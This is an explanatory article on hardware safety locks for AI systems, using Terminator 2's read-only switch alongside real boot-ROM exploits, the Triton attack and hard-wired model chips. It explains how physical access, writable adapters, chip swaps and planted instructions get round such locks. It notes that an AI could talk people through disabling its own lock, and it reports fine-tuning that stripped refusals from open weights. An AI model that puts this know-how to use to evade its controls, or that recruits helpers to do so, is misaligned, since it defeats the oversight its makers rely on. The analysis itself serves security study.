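# Hardware safety locks on AI systems and why physical access defeats them

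## What a hardware safety lock is

A hardware safety lock uses physical circuits or unwritable memory to restrict what an AI system can do or become, so that no software on the machine can lift the restriction. The best-known example is the fictional chip switch in *Terminator 2*, which turns off the robot's ability to learn. Similar locks are common in real devices, though companies built most of them for purposes other than restraining AI. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, gives several examples: iPhones use such mechanisms to block unauthorised applications, Google uses one to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and many video games use one to prevent cheating.

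One of the simplest hardware safety locks is in recent MacBook laptops. When the lid closes, a sensor sends an electrical signal through a small circuit that nobody can reprogram, and the circuit disconnects the microphone within half a second. Depending on the model, it cuts either the line that carries sound data to the processor or a line the microphone needs to run, such as the clock signal. According to Apple's *Hardware microphone disconnect*, the company designed the circuit so that no software can override it, including software that controls the kernel, the core of the operating system.

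The main reason for using hardware is that software cannot override it. An ordinary microphone setting is a value in memory. Malicious software in control of the kernel can change that value while still showing the user that the microphone is off, but it cannot reconnect a wire. Apple's *Hardware security overview* adds that a component with a few well-defined functions has less for an attacker to exploit. The drawback is that a circuit this simple responds only to the position of the laptop's lid, so it blocks an owner who wants to take a call with the lid closed as well as an eavesdropper.

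### Five places for a rule

Suppose an AI model controls a robot's arm, and the company building the robot wants the arm to move slowly whenever a person is near. The engineers could train the model on examples until it slowed down around people. The rule would then be in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that the model uses to compute its outputs. The model could apply the rule using everything it perceives, so it might slow down even for a child half hidden by a curtain. But nobody can read the rule from the weights or be sure that it holds in every case, and anyone who can write to the weights file can train the rule away.

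A filter program is separate software that inspects each command from the model and blocks the ones that break the rule. Its developers can read and test it line by line, but whoever controls the operating system can switch it off.

The engineers could also use the motor controller's firmware to cap the arm's speed, whatever commands arrive. NIST, the American standards institute, describes firmware as software that gives low-level control of a device's hardware and stays in place when the power is off. The cap is fully a hardware lock if the firmware is permanent, but if the device accepts firmware updates, the cap is only as strong as the check on those updates.

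A rule built into the chip's circuits needs no program. For example, the chip that drives the motor could be incapable of delivering more than a certain current. No software could override that limit, even when the robot has good reason to move fast. Proposals to limit what exported AI chips can do are usually less rigid. In two that CNAS describes, secure hardware components enforce either a limit that the exporter can adjust later or a licence that must be renewed when it expires.

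The last type is an external device, such as a switch between the robot and its power supply that a person operates with a button. It need not share memory, a chip or a network with the AI, but its only response to any problem is to cut the power.

In practice, combinations of these five places matter more than any one alone. For example, a circuit can help ensure that the filter program or the file of weights is the one the manufacturer approved, even though the circuit itself cannot determine whether a person is near. The security hardware in phones and consoles mostly works in this indirect way.

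### The parts of a lock

Read-only memory is memory that the running system can read but not change. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* explains that an iPhone's first instructions come from read-only memory called the Boot ROM, whose contents are fixed when the chip is made.

A fuse is a one-time switch on a chip. Blowing it permanently changes a bit from 0 to 1. NVIDIA's *Secure Boot*, a guide to the company's small Jetson computers, gives the example of a fuse value of 1, which can change to 3 or 5 but never to 4, because in binary that would require the last digit to go back to 0. Nintendo's Switch console uses fuses to stop owners from going back to older versions of its software, as jonlu.ca's *How the Nintendo Switch prevents downgrades by irreparably blowing its own fuses* describes. Each version checks for a certain number of blown fuses. If the console has too few,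 the software blows more; if it has too many, the software does not start.

A digital signature is a number computed from a file and a secret key. Only the holder of the secret key can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if the file has changed. The iPhone's Boot ROM contains an Apple public key, which it uses to check that Apple signed the next program to run.

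Secure boot is a start-up process in which each program has to pass such a check before it runs. If an iPhone cannot verify the next program, it stops in a recovery mode, and its owner has to connect it to a computer to restore it.

The root of trust is the first component in this chain of checks, and nothing else checks it. NVIDIA's *Understanding Security* names two foundations for it, immutability and formal verification (a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification). Without verification, immutability can make a flaw permanent. The Switch's root of trust is code in read-only memory, and researchers found an exploitable flaw in it. MITRE's *Unpatchable Hardware Root of Trust*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to devices, uses this case to show that the manufacturer can't repair such code for the same reason that attackers can't rewrite it.

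Attestation is a signed statement from a device about its hardware and the software it is running. An iPhone requires this statement from Apple's AI servers before sending them its owner's data.

### One start-up, from read-only code to a running model

Those servers are a good worked example because Apple has described the whole path to the AI model. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes them as handling requests too demanding for a phone's own processor. They use the iPhone's secure boot and its Secure Enclave, a separate security processor on the same chip, so we can use Apple's description of the phone to fill in the early steps.

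1. Power arrives and the processor runs the code in the Boot ROM. The lock at this point is the read-only memory itself.

2. The Boot ROM code checks Apple's signature on the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system, and runs it only if the signature is good. Here the lock is the signature check, and it depends on the public key in the read-only memory.

3. The bootloader checks the kernel and starts it. On Apple's phones it also places the kernel in a protected region of memory. Once start-up is over, the memory controller blocks every attempt to write to that region, and the hardware that turns this protection on then locks too, according to Apple's *Operating system integrity*. An attacker who gets in later, through a flaw in some running program, still should not be able to rewrite the kernel.

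4. The Secure Enclave loads a list of the programs that may run. Apple has signed the list and approved it for that particular server, and nobody can add to it while the server is running. Apple also left out the tools with which administrators usually log in to a server from a distance.

5. The server loads the AI model. Apple applies the same integrity protection to the model's files as to the operating system, so weights that someone had altered in storage ought to fail the check.

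6. The server attests to its software, and the user's phone compares the attestation with a public log of approved versions. The phone encrypts its request so that only servers that match the log can read it. This last lock acts from outside: an altered server might run perfectly well, but it should receive no requests.

These checks verify where the code and the weights came from, not what the model does. A model that behaves dangerously passes every step if Apple has signed it, and a rule that exists only in the weights is still only as reliable as training made it. The hardware keeps the approved version in place, which gives whoever has the signing key the power to change the rule.

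Apple is unusual in making the chip, the operating system and the server. A robot manufacturer is more likely to buy its computer from another company. NVIDIA, for instance, offers the Jetson Thor for robots that run vision-language-action models, which are AI models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. NVIDIA's *Security Keys List* describes a chain that also begins with read-only code on the chip and passes through several loading stages. The chain is anchored by a fingerprint of up to sixteen public keys, stored in the fuses. But the trust based on the fuses ends at the bootloader, and a different set of keys governs what loads afterwards. The robot's manufacturer also has to generate the keys and burn the fuses, and if it skips this step, the robot ships without the lock. Even a manufacturer that completes it still has to extend the checks to the file of weights.

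### Threat models and physical access

Whether a lock is secure depends on its threat model, which specifies the attackers it is meant to withstand and the means they have. The MacBook's microphone circuit is meant to protect against software attacks. Apple doesn't claim that it would stop someone who takes the laptop apart.

Game consoles need a much harsher threat model than PCs. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) reports a talk on the Xbox by Tony Chen of Microsoft, who said that PC security protects the owner from outsiders, whereas the likely attacker of an Xbox is its owner, who has the machine at home and can use any tool on the market. A robot or an AI server is far more like the Xbox than the PC when the person who has it wants to remove its restrictions.

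Physical access means the ability to touch, open, measure, alter or replace the hardware. It matters because many protections are designed on the assumption that nobody has it. Anderson writes in *Tamper Resistance* (2020), a chapter of his textbook on security engineering, that if a computer cannot resist tampering, the attacker can change the software. CNAS notes that the designers of commercial hardware mechanisms do not typically plan for a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip.

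"Physical access" covers very different situations. The briefest is a minute at a port. Security researchers call this the "evil maid" attack, after a hotel employee who finds a guest's laptop unattended. *When Lightning Strikes Thrice* (Ruytenberg, 2020) uses this threat model to study the Thunderbolt connector. The attacker can use only the connections on the outside of the machine and has to leave before the owner returns.

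The person most likely to get an hour with the case open is the engineer who comes to do repairs. Banks keep the keys that protect customers' PINs in tamper-resistant computers, and early models erased the keys whenever someone lifted the lid. Anderson calls the maintenance engineer the difficult opponent for these devices, because an engineer could disable the sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next. A bank can send a guard along, but Anderson doubts that a guard on the minimum wage can tell which tools a specialist should be using.

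ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft from the EU's cybersecurity agency, tells evaluators how to score the effort behind an attack on a security chip, with more points meaning a more resistant chip. (A final text has applied since 16 December 2025, according to the agency's catalogue page, ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024).) An attack scores points for the time it takes, in bands from under an hour to over a month, and for the expertise, inside knowledge of the design, number of samples and equipment it requires. Equipment counts as standard up to €10,000, specialised up to €200,000 and bespoke above that.

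The scoring has two parts, one for working out the attack and one for repeating it on another device. Devising an attack scores 15 points if it takes an expert more than a month and needs a bespoke machine, but uses only public information and fewer than ten samples. With good instructions, someone competent but not expert might repeat it within a day on specialised equipment, which scores 9. The second score is typically lower because a lock that is very hard to break the first time can be fairly easy to break again.

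Price is probably the weakest part of the scale. A focused ion beam machine, which can cut and rewire microscopic circuits, belongs to the bespoke class, yet Anderson found that anyone could rent one for about $100 an hour. ENISA lets evaluators lower the class if a machine can be rented, and says that few operators have the skill to use such machines.

ENISA gives three reasons why an attacker may want many identical units: an attack may work only some of the time, it may destroy several devices before it succeeds, or it may need information from several copies. Someone who buys a hundred robots can ruin ninety-nine of them to learn how to open one. If each robot has its own secret key, the buyer has opened only that robot. But if all of them share a master key, the half of ENISA's score that covers repeating the attack is zero, because the buyer has already done the hard part of attacking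 the others.

### Who has the machine

In 1991, IBM proposed a ranking of attackers that people in the field still cite. Its three classes are clever outsiders, who have modest equipment and look for existing weaknesses; knowledgeable insiders, who have specialised training and good tools; and funded organisations, which can assemble whole teams. Anderson considers the ranking somewhat dated because outsiders now rent the equipment that once set funded organisations apart, and the top class now includes commercial competitors and university groups, among them his own.

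A person's relation to the machine is a better guide to what a lock has to withstand. An owner has unlimited time, can usually buy another unit, and may feel entitled to do as they like with what they paid for. A thief tends to have one unit and a deadline. ENISA gives the example of a card that holds only its own keys, which the issuer cancels within days of a reported loss. An attack that takes a week is useless to the thief of such a card, but one that takes a year may still be worthwhile if the card holds keys for the whole system. A technician makes short but repeated visits and has permission to open the case.

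A captor takes the machine from the side that was using it, often without warning. Navies faced this problem long before computers, and weighted their codebooks so they would sink if a crew about to lose its ship threw them overboard.

A state can do all of this and can also reach the hardware before its user does, in the factory or in transit. Apple, for example, guards against such tampering with its AI servers by taking high-resolution images of the components before sealing each server, checking the machine again on arrival, and having an outside observer watch the process. Even so, Apple's threat model includes an attacker who defeats some of a server's hardware protections and perhaps extracts the data it is processing. Apple therefore aims to make such attacks expensive on a large scale and to route requests so that nobody can steer a chosen user's data to the compromised machine.

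Microsoft planned for hostile owners of the Xbox One from the start, but one eventually broke its security. In *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*, Schneier reported in March 2026 on a hardware attack that gives complete control of the console and that no update can repair. The more general claim is that physical access defeats the lock, because anyone with the machine and enough time, tools and spare copies can remove any restriction its makers built in.

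## The read-only switch in Terminator 2

In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), two people reach a robot's locked chip in less than a minute of screen time, without a spare robot to practise on. The robot is a T-800, a soldier built by Skynet, a military AI that will one day be at war with humanity. The human resistance has sent it back in time to protect John Connor, the boy who will grow up to lead them. While John and his mother Sarah are hiding with it in an abandoned garage, they discuss whether it could learn things nobody programmed into it, and so become more human. It answers that its processor is a learning computer, "but Skynet presets the switch to read-only when we're sent out alone."

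The Connors decide to reset the switch, and the T-800 talks them through it. They turn two locking cylinders in its skull, open a cover, break a seal, take out a shock-damping assembly and pull the chip out by a tab, which shuts the robot down. They find the switch, a small pin, but Sarah wants to destroy the chip instead. She doesn't trust the machine, she knows how hard these things are to kill, and she may not get another chance. John replies that the robot is their only proof of the coming war and that it is his friend. He adds that nobody else will follow him as a leader if his own mother won't listen to him. She gives in. When the T-800 restarts and asks whether there was a problem, they tell it there wasn't.

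Cinema audiences in 1991 saw none of this. ScreenCrush's *The Most Important Scene in Terminator History Is a Deleted One* explains that director James Cameron cut away from Arnold Schwarzenegger in the middle of his answer and dubbed in a new line: "The more contact I have with humans, the more I learn." So in the released film, the robot learns all the time and has no lock. The Special Edition later restored the operation. *The Terminator FAQ v3.20* (Loepelmann, 2001), a fan reference work, lists the added footage as three minutes and 32 seconds long.

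In commentary quoted by ScreenCrush, Cameron says he cut the scene for time, because the film was running at about two hours and 40 minutes and he was aiming for two hours and 20. Co-writer William Wisher told Carr in *Exclusive Interview* (2017) that the scene was in the script, and said more generally that scenes were cut in the edit either for time or because they weren't working as intended. Cameron says it is the only deleted scene he misses, because it is a pivotal moment for John.

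### What the switch forbids

The robot follows John's instructions and keeps track of events before anyone touches the switch, so "read-only" can't mean that it stores nothing new. Larry Yaeger, an Apple engineer who worked on neural networks, was the film's technical adviser. According to *All About The Design of the Terminator's CPU* (2023), an article on a fan site, he wrote an essay about the film's technology for the 2000 DVD. In *T2 and Technology*, Yaeger interprets the switch as turning off some areas of learning while the robot keeps adding to its knowledge of the world and making plans.

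Yaeger thought nobody yet understood brains well enough to explain how this could work, though he noted that drugs and brain injuries can affect short-term and long-term memory separately. Language models now work this way. Their weights normally stay fixed during a conversation, but they can still use what the person said a minute earlier.

If the switch freezes the T-800's weights, it isn't obvious which of the robot's later changes depended on unfreezing them. After the operation, John teaches it to say "No problemo", which it could presumably have stored as a fact with its weights still frozen. Later it asks him why people cry, which looks more like a change in the robot itself.

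Skynet sets the switch to protect itself. Yaeger suggests that soldiers that became self-aware and wanted to survive might no longer be willing to die for Skynet, and might turn on it as it had turned on humans. The film's other robot, the liquid-metal T-1000, fits this explanation. In *The Tin Man Gets His Heart*, an oral history of the production, Cameron describes it as an experimental weapon that its own makers are terrified to use. According to TV Tropes, a fan wiki, the novelisation explains that Skynet can't set the T-1000 to read-only and is afraid it will rebel.

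The first danger in Skynet's threat model is therefore the robot's own development. Yaeger adds a second, a software virus. Neither covers a person who has the robot's head open. This omission is odd because Skynet sets the switch on robots that go out alone, and those are the easiest to capture. Setting it then suggests that Skynet supervises its robots at home and relies on the lock where it can't supervise them.

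### Yaeger's two questions

When Yaeger first read the script, he questioned why Skynet would make the lock switchable, when that allows someone to undo it, and why it would use a physical switch instead of a software one.

Yaeger answers the first question by pointing out that the processor is a learning system, so Skynet has to teach it before setting it to read-only. He also considers the objection that Skynet could train one processor and copy it to make all the others, which would then never need to learn. He replies that copying might be impossible, or that the robots might occasionally face situations too difficult for them in read-only mode.

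The second reply doesn't help a robot on a solo mission. The robot shuts down when its chip comes out, so it can't reset its own switch and would need another machine to do the work or a trip back to base. The first reply wouldn't help a designer today, since copying trained weights from one machine to another is routine. A designer might still want a lock that opens, to correct mistakes in the training.

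Yaeger supposes that Skynet made the switch physical to prevent a virus from invading its army and turning the soldiers against it, since "viruses can't flip physical switches." Even a virus that controlled every program in the T-800 couldn't move the pin. Apple's microphone circuit works on the same principle.

However, anyone who can reach the pin can move it, whether a technician working for Skynet or a boy in a garage. The shock-damping assembly around the chip protects it from bullets and crashes, but none of the steps the T-800 lists requires a key or a code. Cyberdyne, the company that will go on to build Skynet, is more careful with the smashed chip of an earlier Terminator, which it keeps in a vault that opens only when two keys are turned at the same time.

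Software can also get round the switch, because the T-800 can talk. It can't move the pin while it is shut down, but it knows the whole procedure and describes it to people who are willing to carry it out. A virus that controlled its speech could do the same and give people a good reason to help. Yaeger's answer holds only if nobody nearby does what the robot suggests, which is a demanding condition for any AI system that can recruit human helpers.

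The resistance had already defeated Skynet's purpose before the scene begins. It had captured this T-800 and reprogrammed it to protect John, and the switch was still set to read-only afterwards. The robot's mission may be stored somewhere the switch doesn't cover, or the resistance may have unlocked the chip, rewritten the mission and locked it again. Cameron and Wisher leave this open, but either way the switch didn't stop a new owner from giving the robot new goals. If the resistance did lock the chip again, it may have had much the same reason as Skynet, since it wouldn't want experience to turn its bodyguard back into a killer.

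### Other locks Skynet could have used

With a fuse in place of the switch, Skynet would train the robot and then blow the fuse to disable learning for good. The Connors would open the head and find no switch. They would need a laboratory that could rewire the chip around the fuse, or a way to disturb the chip so that it misread the fuse, a kind of attack that works on some real processors. They could also try to copy the robot's mind onto another chip whose fuse was intact, but the only other chip they know of in 1995 is the smashed one at Cyberdyne. Skynet couldn't unlock the robot either, so if a mission needed more learning than read-only mode allows, Skynet would have to send a different machine.

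Unwritable memory would be even harder to bypass. The factory would fix the weights in the physical structure of the chip, so there would be no learning mode to turn back on. The Connors could in principle read the weights, but they would need to copy them to a chip with writable memory and learning circuits. Nobody in 1995 makes such a chip, so their best hope would be Miles Dyson, the Cyberdyne engineer who is a few months away from inventing Skynet's processor. The drawback for Skynet is that it would have to manufacture a new chip to correct any mistake in the training.

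A signature check would suit Skynet better if it wanted to be able to unlock its own machines. The chip would start learning only after receiving an order that carried Skynet's digital signature, so the Connors would need Skynet's secret key as well as access to the chip. The T-800 couldn't help them much, because it would hold only the public key. They couldn't steal the secret key from Skynet either, because Skynet doesn't go online until August 1997. They would have to attack the check itself, by replacing the public key in the chip with their own or by making the chip skip the verification.

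But this lock partly loses the advantage that Yaeger saw in a physical switch. The order to unlock is now data that some program or circuit has to process, and a flaw there might let a virus in. Skynet could reduce the risk by requiring both a signed order and a manual change to the pin, though it would then have to send someone to the robot each time.

The last alternative is a chip that erases itself on removal, like the bank computers that erased their keys when someone lifted the lid. The Connors would have pulled out an empty chip. To avoid that, they would need to stop the sensors from detecting the removal or already have a copy of the chip's contents. The T-800 might be able to tell them how the sensors worked, so Skynet should leave that information out of the T-800's files.

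Self-erasure also has drawbacks for a soldier. People shoot the T-800 repeatedly and it gets into several crashes, so a sensor that mistook a hard knock for the chip's removal could wipe a loyal robot in the middle of a mission. Self-erasure would also help Sarah, who at that moment only wants to destroy the machine. And it probably wouldn't have kept the technology from Cyberdyne. Dyson says the earlier chip was smashed and didn't work but still gave his team ideas, and that all his work was based on it. This suggests they learned from how the chip was built, which erasing its memory wouldn't change.

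### How real AI systems differ from the T-800

The T-800's mind is on a single chip that fits in one hand. The weights of a large AI model are a file, which usually exists in several copies and may be spread across many chips when the model runs. Pulling out one of those chips would at most interrupt one copy, and smashing the hardware would leave the other copies intact. Someone who stole the file could train it on their own computers, where a switch on the original machine would have no effect. The film more closely matches a robot that carries its own computer, although its manufacturer would presumably keep a copy of the weights.

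The T-800 is also unusually cooperative, sitting still and giving accurate directions. Someone who wants to unlock a games console has to work out the design from the outside. In ENISA's terms, the Connors only have to repeat an attack, not devise one. The scene therefore makes a first attack on an unfamiliar machine look far too easy, though it is a fairer picture of attacks that follow published instructions.

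Skynet uses the lock to keep its soldiers obedient in a war against humanity, so the audience wants the Connors to succeed, and the robot's new freedom turns out well for them. But a household robot could have the same lock, and someone who wanted to train it to hurt somebody could open its head and move the pin just as easily.

Nobody in the garage suggests the cautious option of putting the chip back with the switch still at read-only. Sarah wants to destroy the robot, and John wants it to learn. John says that they need the robot and that it is his friend, but these are reasons to keep it, not to change the switch. The robot had already helped him rescue his mother while the switch was at read-only.

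## What read-only memory does and does not protect

Read-only memory prevents anyone from changing a safety rule stored in it. It doesn't prevent anyone from replacing the memory itself, bypassing the check that applies the rule, or copying the rule, though people often assume it does. Suppose a robot's top speed is a number in a read-only chip. No program on the robot can rewrite that number. But a technician could swap the chip for one with a higher number, a bug could let someone run the motor without the program that looks up the number, and anyone who can read the chip can copy its contents.

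Even the first protection depends on how the memory works. In some chips, the factory builds the data into the circuit, and changing it requires rebuilding the circuit. Many other devices use ordinary rewritable memory with something that blocks writing, like the switch on the T-800's chip, so the memory is read-only only while the block is on.

### Chromebooks and the owner's screwdriver

A Chromebook is a laptop that runs Google's ChromeOS. The first program it runs is firmware stored in a flash chip, which is rewritable memory. This firmware checks the next program before loading it. A wire to the chip carries a write-protect signal, and while the signal is on, the chip rejects every attempt to change the region holding the firmware. According to Chromium's *Write protection*, a guide from the open-source project behind ChromeOS, this protection works even against an attacker who has taken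 over the whole operating system. When the laptop restarts, the untouched firmware detects the damage and begins a recovery.

In older Chromebooks, a screw inside the case controls the write-protect signal, and an owner who removes the screw can rewrite the firmware. Newer models use a separate security chip that can restrict rewriting to the owner, though on some of them opening the case is still enough to bypass the restriction.

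Google deliberately left this way to change the firmware. The Chromium project explains that buyers fully own their laptops and should be free to run Windows, Linux or firmware they wrote themselves. Google's engineers also need to correct the firmware while developing a new model. The project wanted only to make removing the protection require prolonged physical access and some effort, which keeps out malicious software and a stranger who has the laptop for a minute.

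Chromium's *Firmware / EC write protection* notes that once someone has cleared the flash chip's protection settings, the "read-only" region stays writable even if they put the screw back. An inspector who opens the laptop and finds the screw in place therefore can't conclude that the firmware is the original, or even that it is protected now.

The write-protect signal blocks writes from the laptop's own processor, but it doesn't stop someone from opening the case and replacing the separate chip that holds the firmware. Some recent Chromebooks guard against this with a security chip called Ti50. MrChromebox, a site for people who install their own firmware on Chromebooks, explains that Ti50 checks the read-only firmware and its protection settings at every start. If either check fails, Ti50 holds the main processor in reset, so the laptop neither starts nor enters recovery mode. Someone who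 secretly swapped the firmware would probably leave the owner with a laptop that won't start rather than a compromised one. The designers had to add Ti50's check to protect against replacement, and the owner can turn that off too.

### A key left in the wrong position

In 2017, malware called Triton reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. A safety controller is separate from the computers that run the plant and shuts equipment down when conditions become dangerous. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of course notes on industrial security, describes Triton as the first known malware designed to attack safety controllers.

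The controllers were Schneider Electric's Triconex model, which has a switch operated by a physical key. Cisco's *How does Triton attack Triconex industrial safety systems* explains that the controller accepts new programs when the key is in the "program" position and rejects them in other positions, such as "run". Malware can't turn a key, so in theory the switch was a strong lock against a remote attacker.

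But the key was already in the "program" position while the plant was operating, as the industrial security company Dragos reported. The attackers gained remote access to an engineer's workstation and used it to try to reprogram the controllers, according to Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported*. They failed because their malware accidentally caused an error, and the safety system detected it and shut down safely.

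The attackers didn't need physical access to get past this lock, because someone with legitimate access had left the key in "program". They may have done so to save engineers a trip to the controller for each update. After the attack, Schneider advised customers never to leave the key in that position except when configuring the controller, and to remove and secure it, according to Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also recommended displaying an alarm on operators' screens whenever the key is in "program".

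A robot with a physical learning switch would have the same problem if its owner wanted to retrain it every week. Learning would often be switched on, perhaps all the time, so a remote attacker would only have to wait.

### Flaws that nobody can repair

The boot code in an iPhone or a Nintendo Switch is strictly read-only. Attackers got past it without changing it, by finding mistakes that let them run their own programs without a valid signature. The manufacturers couldn't repair the devices they had already sold.

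The iPhone flaw became public in September 2019, when a researcher known as axi0mX released an exploit called checkm8. It affects phones from the iPhone 4S to the iPhone X. Hatleback, Dormann and Manion classify the flaw as a use-after-free bug in their advisory for CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates reports of security flaws. The boot code keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it for other purposes, so an attacker can fill that memory with their own data. The attacker has to connect the phone to a computer as the phone starts. The only guaranteed fix Hatleback and colleagues found is to replace the phone.

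The damage was limited because restarting the phone undoes any changes the attacker made to its software. The flaw also doesn't expose the data that the Secure Enclave protects, unless the attacker has the owner's PIN or fingerprint. The Secure Enclave is a separate processor, so bypassing the first check in the chain doesn't unlock that data.

On June 18, 2026, the security firm Paradigm Shift published usbliter8, a similar exploit for the boot code of Apple's later A12 and A13 chips. Paganini (2026) points out in *usbliter8 Brings Unpatchable BootROM Exploit to Apple A12 and A13 Devices* that every device with these chips will have the flaw for as long as it works. The exploit combines a hardware fault in the USB controller with a configuration mistake in the boot code, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips*, and it too requires physical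 access. Since checkm8 covers the A5 to the A11, public exploits now exist for the boot code of every main iPhone chip Apple introduced from 2011 to 2019.

The Switch flaw, called Fusée Gelée, is the most instructive of the three because its discoverer explained it in detail. Temkin (2018), in *Vulnerability Disclosure*, describes a recovery mode in the console's NVIDIA processor that accepts commands over USB and is meant to run only signed ones. But the boot code loads a whole message into memory before it checks the signature. Another part of the USB code answers simple requests, and for a few of them it copies as much data as the connected computer asks for, even when the correct answer is only two bytes long. The excess overwrites the address of the instruction the processor should return to next. The processor then runs code from the attacker's message without checking its signature.

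NVIDIA had allowed for mistakes in the boot code by letting the processor apply small patches stored in its fuses. But a fuse burned at the end of production blocks access, by design, to the fuses that hold the patches, so not even the manufacturer can add one to a finished console. Temkin therefore proposed no solution for devices customers already had, and recommended a patch for those still to be made.

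Temkin planned to publish in June 2018, or sooner if another group released the exploit first, because one was already advertising something similar for sale. The code came out in April. That month, The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018) reported that Temkin was also working on replacement firmware that owners could install using the exploit.

Fusée Gelée also let people copy protected boot code that nobody could write to. The boot code normally hides part of itself and the secret keys stored in the fuses before it hands over to the next program. Temkin's program takes control earlier, while everything is still readable. A demonstration version displays information from the fuses and the protected code on the console's screen.

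A manufacturer could try to avoid these problems by writing boot code with no mistakes, which is easier if the code is short. But even perfect code can go wrong if someone physically disturbs the chip while the code runs, an attack known as fault injection.

### AI models built into circuits

Most AI models run from rewritable memory, where any program with the right permissions can alter the weights. In February 2026 a Toronto company called Taalas released a chip with the weights built in. It runs Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model from Meta with eight billion weights. The company did this for speed and cost, not safety. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Taalas co-founder Bajic reports that the chip produces about 17,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second for each user, nearly ten times the previous best. The model loses some quality because the chip stores most weights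 very coarsely, in three or six bits each.

The weights are in mask ROM, memory whose contents the factory sets through the pattern of the chip's layers. Taalas told The Next Platform (*Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference*, 2026) that a single transistor both stores a weight and does the multiplication that uses it, though the company is keeping the method secret. The whole model fits on about eight square centimetres of silicon, whereas Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) had estimated in *BitROM* that a seven-billion-weight Llama would need more than 1,000. Their own design saved space by using a different kind of model, whose weights can each take only three values.

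The chipmaker AMD (2026) announced in August that it would buy Taalas, a start-up that hard-wires models into chips, and combine the technology with its own AI processors. *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026) reported that AMD completed the purchase on November 17 for about $2.9 billion, part of which depends on later conditions. Taalas had planned to deploy a much larger model on its second generation of chips this winter.

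Changing the built-in weights means making new chips. Taalas has kept this fairly cheap by confining the differences between models to two metal layers, and says it can go from new weights to working cards in two months. But the weights in an existing chip are as permanent as the boot code in a Nintendo Switch. If the model turned out to behave dangerously, the manufacturer couldn't fix that chip by retraining the model.

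The manufacturer could still load an adapter, a small set of extra weights in ordinary writable memory that adjusts what the main weights do. The Taalas chip supports the most common kind, called LoRA, or low-rank adaptation. A language model does most of its work by multiplying a list of numbers x by large tables of weights. If W is one of the tables, the circuit computes Wx. A LoRA adapter adds two thin tables, A and B, and the chip computes

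Wx + BAx = (W + BA)x.

The result is the same as changing the weights from W to W + BA, although W itself stays the same. The adapter is also small. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 16, meaning that A has 16 rows and B has 16 columns, has only 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many.

Researchers working on similar chips have made the same choice. *ROMA* (2025) describes a design that puts the main model in read-only memory and its adapters in writable memory, and *BitROM* also includes adapters. This makes commercial sense because customers want to fit one chip to different tasks. The Kaitchup's newsletter article *Taalas HC1* presents the ability to add large adapters on top of "frozen" weights as an advantage.

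Writable adapter memory leaves a large gap in a safety lock. If a company trains a robot's model never to push people and then builds the weights into a chip like this one, anyone who can write to the adapter memory may be able to train that rule away without touching the read-only part. With Llama, they could prepare the adapter on an ordinary computer because Meta publishes the weights, although they might have to tune it to the coarser version on the chip. The robot's manufacturer could require a signature on every adapter, or it could leave out adapters altogether and lose its only quick way to correct the model.

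Neither choice would stop someone from replacing the chip, which Taalas sells on a card that plugs into a standard slot. If the robot's computer has such a slot and doesn't check what is in it, the simplest way to change the read-only model is to plug in a different card.

### Why a frozen model still responds to new inputs

Even without adapters, a hard-wired model can behave in ways its makers never saw. Its output depends on both its weights and its input, which is everything the model is given to process. Read-only memory fixes the weights but places no limit on the input, and a model that ignored its input would be useless. Similarly, a pocket calculator's circuits never change, but it gives different answers to different sums.

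As a language model processes each token of a conversation, it saves intermediate results in a working memory called the KV cache and uses them to compute every later token. This cache has to be writable, so the Taalas chip has a separate block of memory for it next to the read-only weights. If someone tells a household robot that the blue cup is broken, that information goes into the cache, and the robot can avoid the cup for the rest of the conversation. If the robot also saves notes to a file and reads them back the next morning, it can remember the cup for years even though its weights never change.

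A person with bad intentions can use the same route. They might tell the robot that the man in the kitchen is a burglar, or show its camera a written instruction that appears to come from the manufacturer. Whether the robot is deceived depends on its training, and read-only memory preserves both the strengths and the weaknesses of that training. If one sentence reliably makes the model misbehave, it will probably do so on every chip with the same weights until someone adds a filter, loads an adapter or replaces the hardware.

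A robot that learns by changing its own weights could slowly drift away from the behaviour its makers tested, and an attacker could speed this up by feeding it bad examples. If the weights are frozen, those examples affect the robot only while they remain in its working memory or saved notes. Erasing both returns the model to the version its makers tested, which is an advantage over a model that has absorbed the examples into its weights.

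### Copying the weights

Any computer that runs a model has to read the model's weights, so making them read-only can't keep them secret. On most machines the weights pass from storage to the processor as ordinary data, and a person who controls the machine can copy them unless something else prevents it. The usual protection is encryption, which depends on keeping a key secret inside a machine that the attacker holds.

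Hard-wired weights may be harder to copy. The Taalas chip multiplies each weight where it is stored, so the weights don't have to travel to a separate processor, and there may be no command that reads them out. But if two metal layers distinguish one model from another, the pattern of those layers must contain the weights, and a laboratory could in principle strip the chip down and photograph the layers. With eight billion weights and a secret encoding, this would be a large job. Nobody has a reason to attempt it for Llama, but they might if OpenAI or Anthropic ordered chips for their private models, a scenario The Next Platform describes as easy to imagine.

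Once someone has a copy of the model, they can retrain it on a computer without the robot's locks, for a small fraction of the original training cost.

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested how far their safety training could be removed, because anyone would be able to download the weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues gave the larger model further training that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. It then refused almost none of them and kept its general abilities. The researchers had far more expertise than a typical thief, but the result shows that a capable person who has the weights can remove this kind of safety training.

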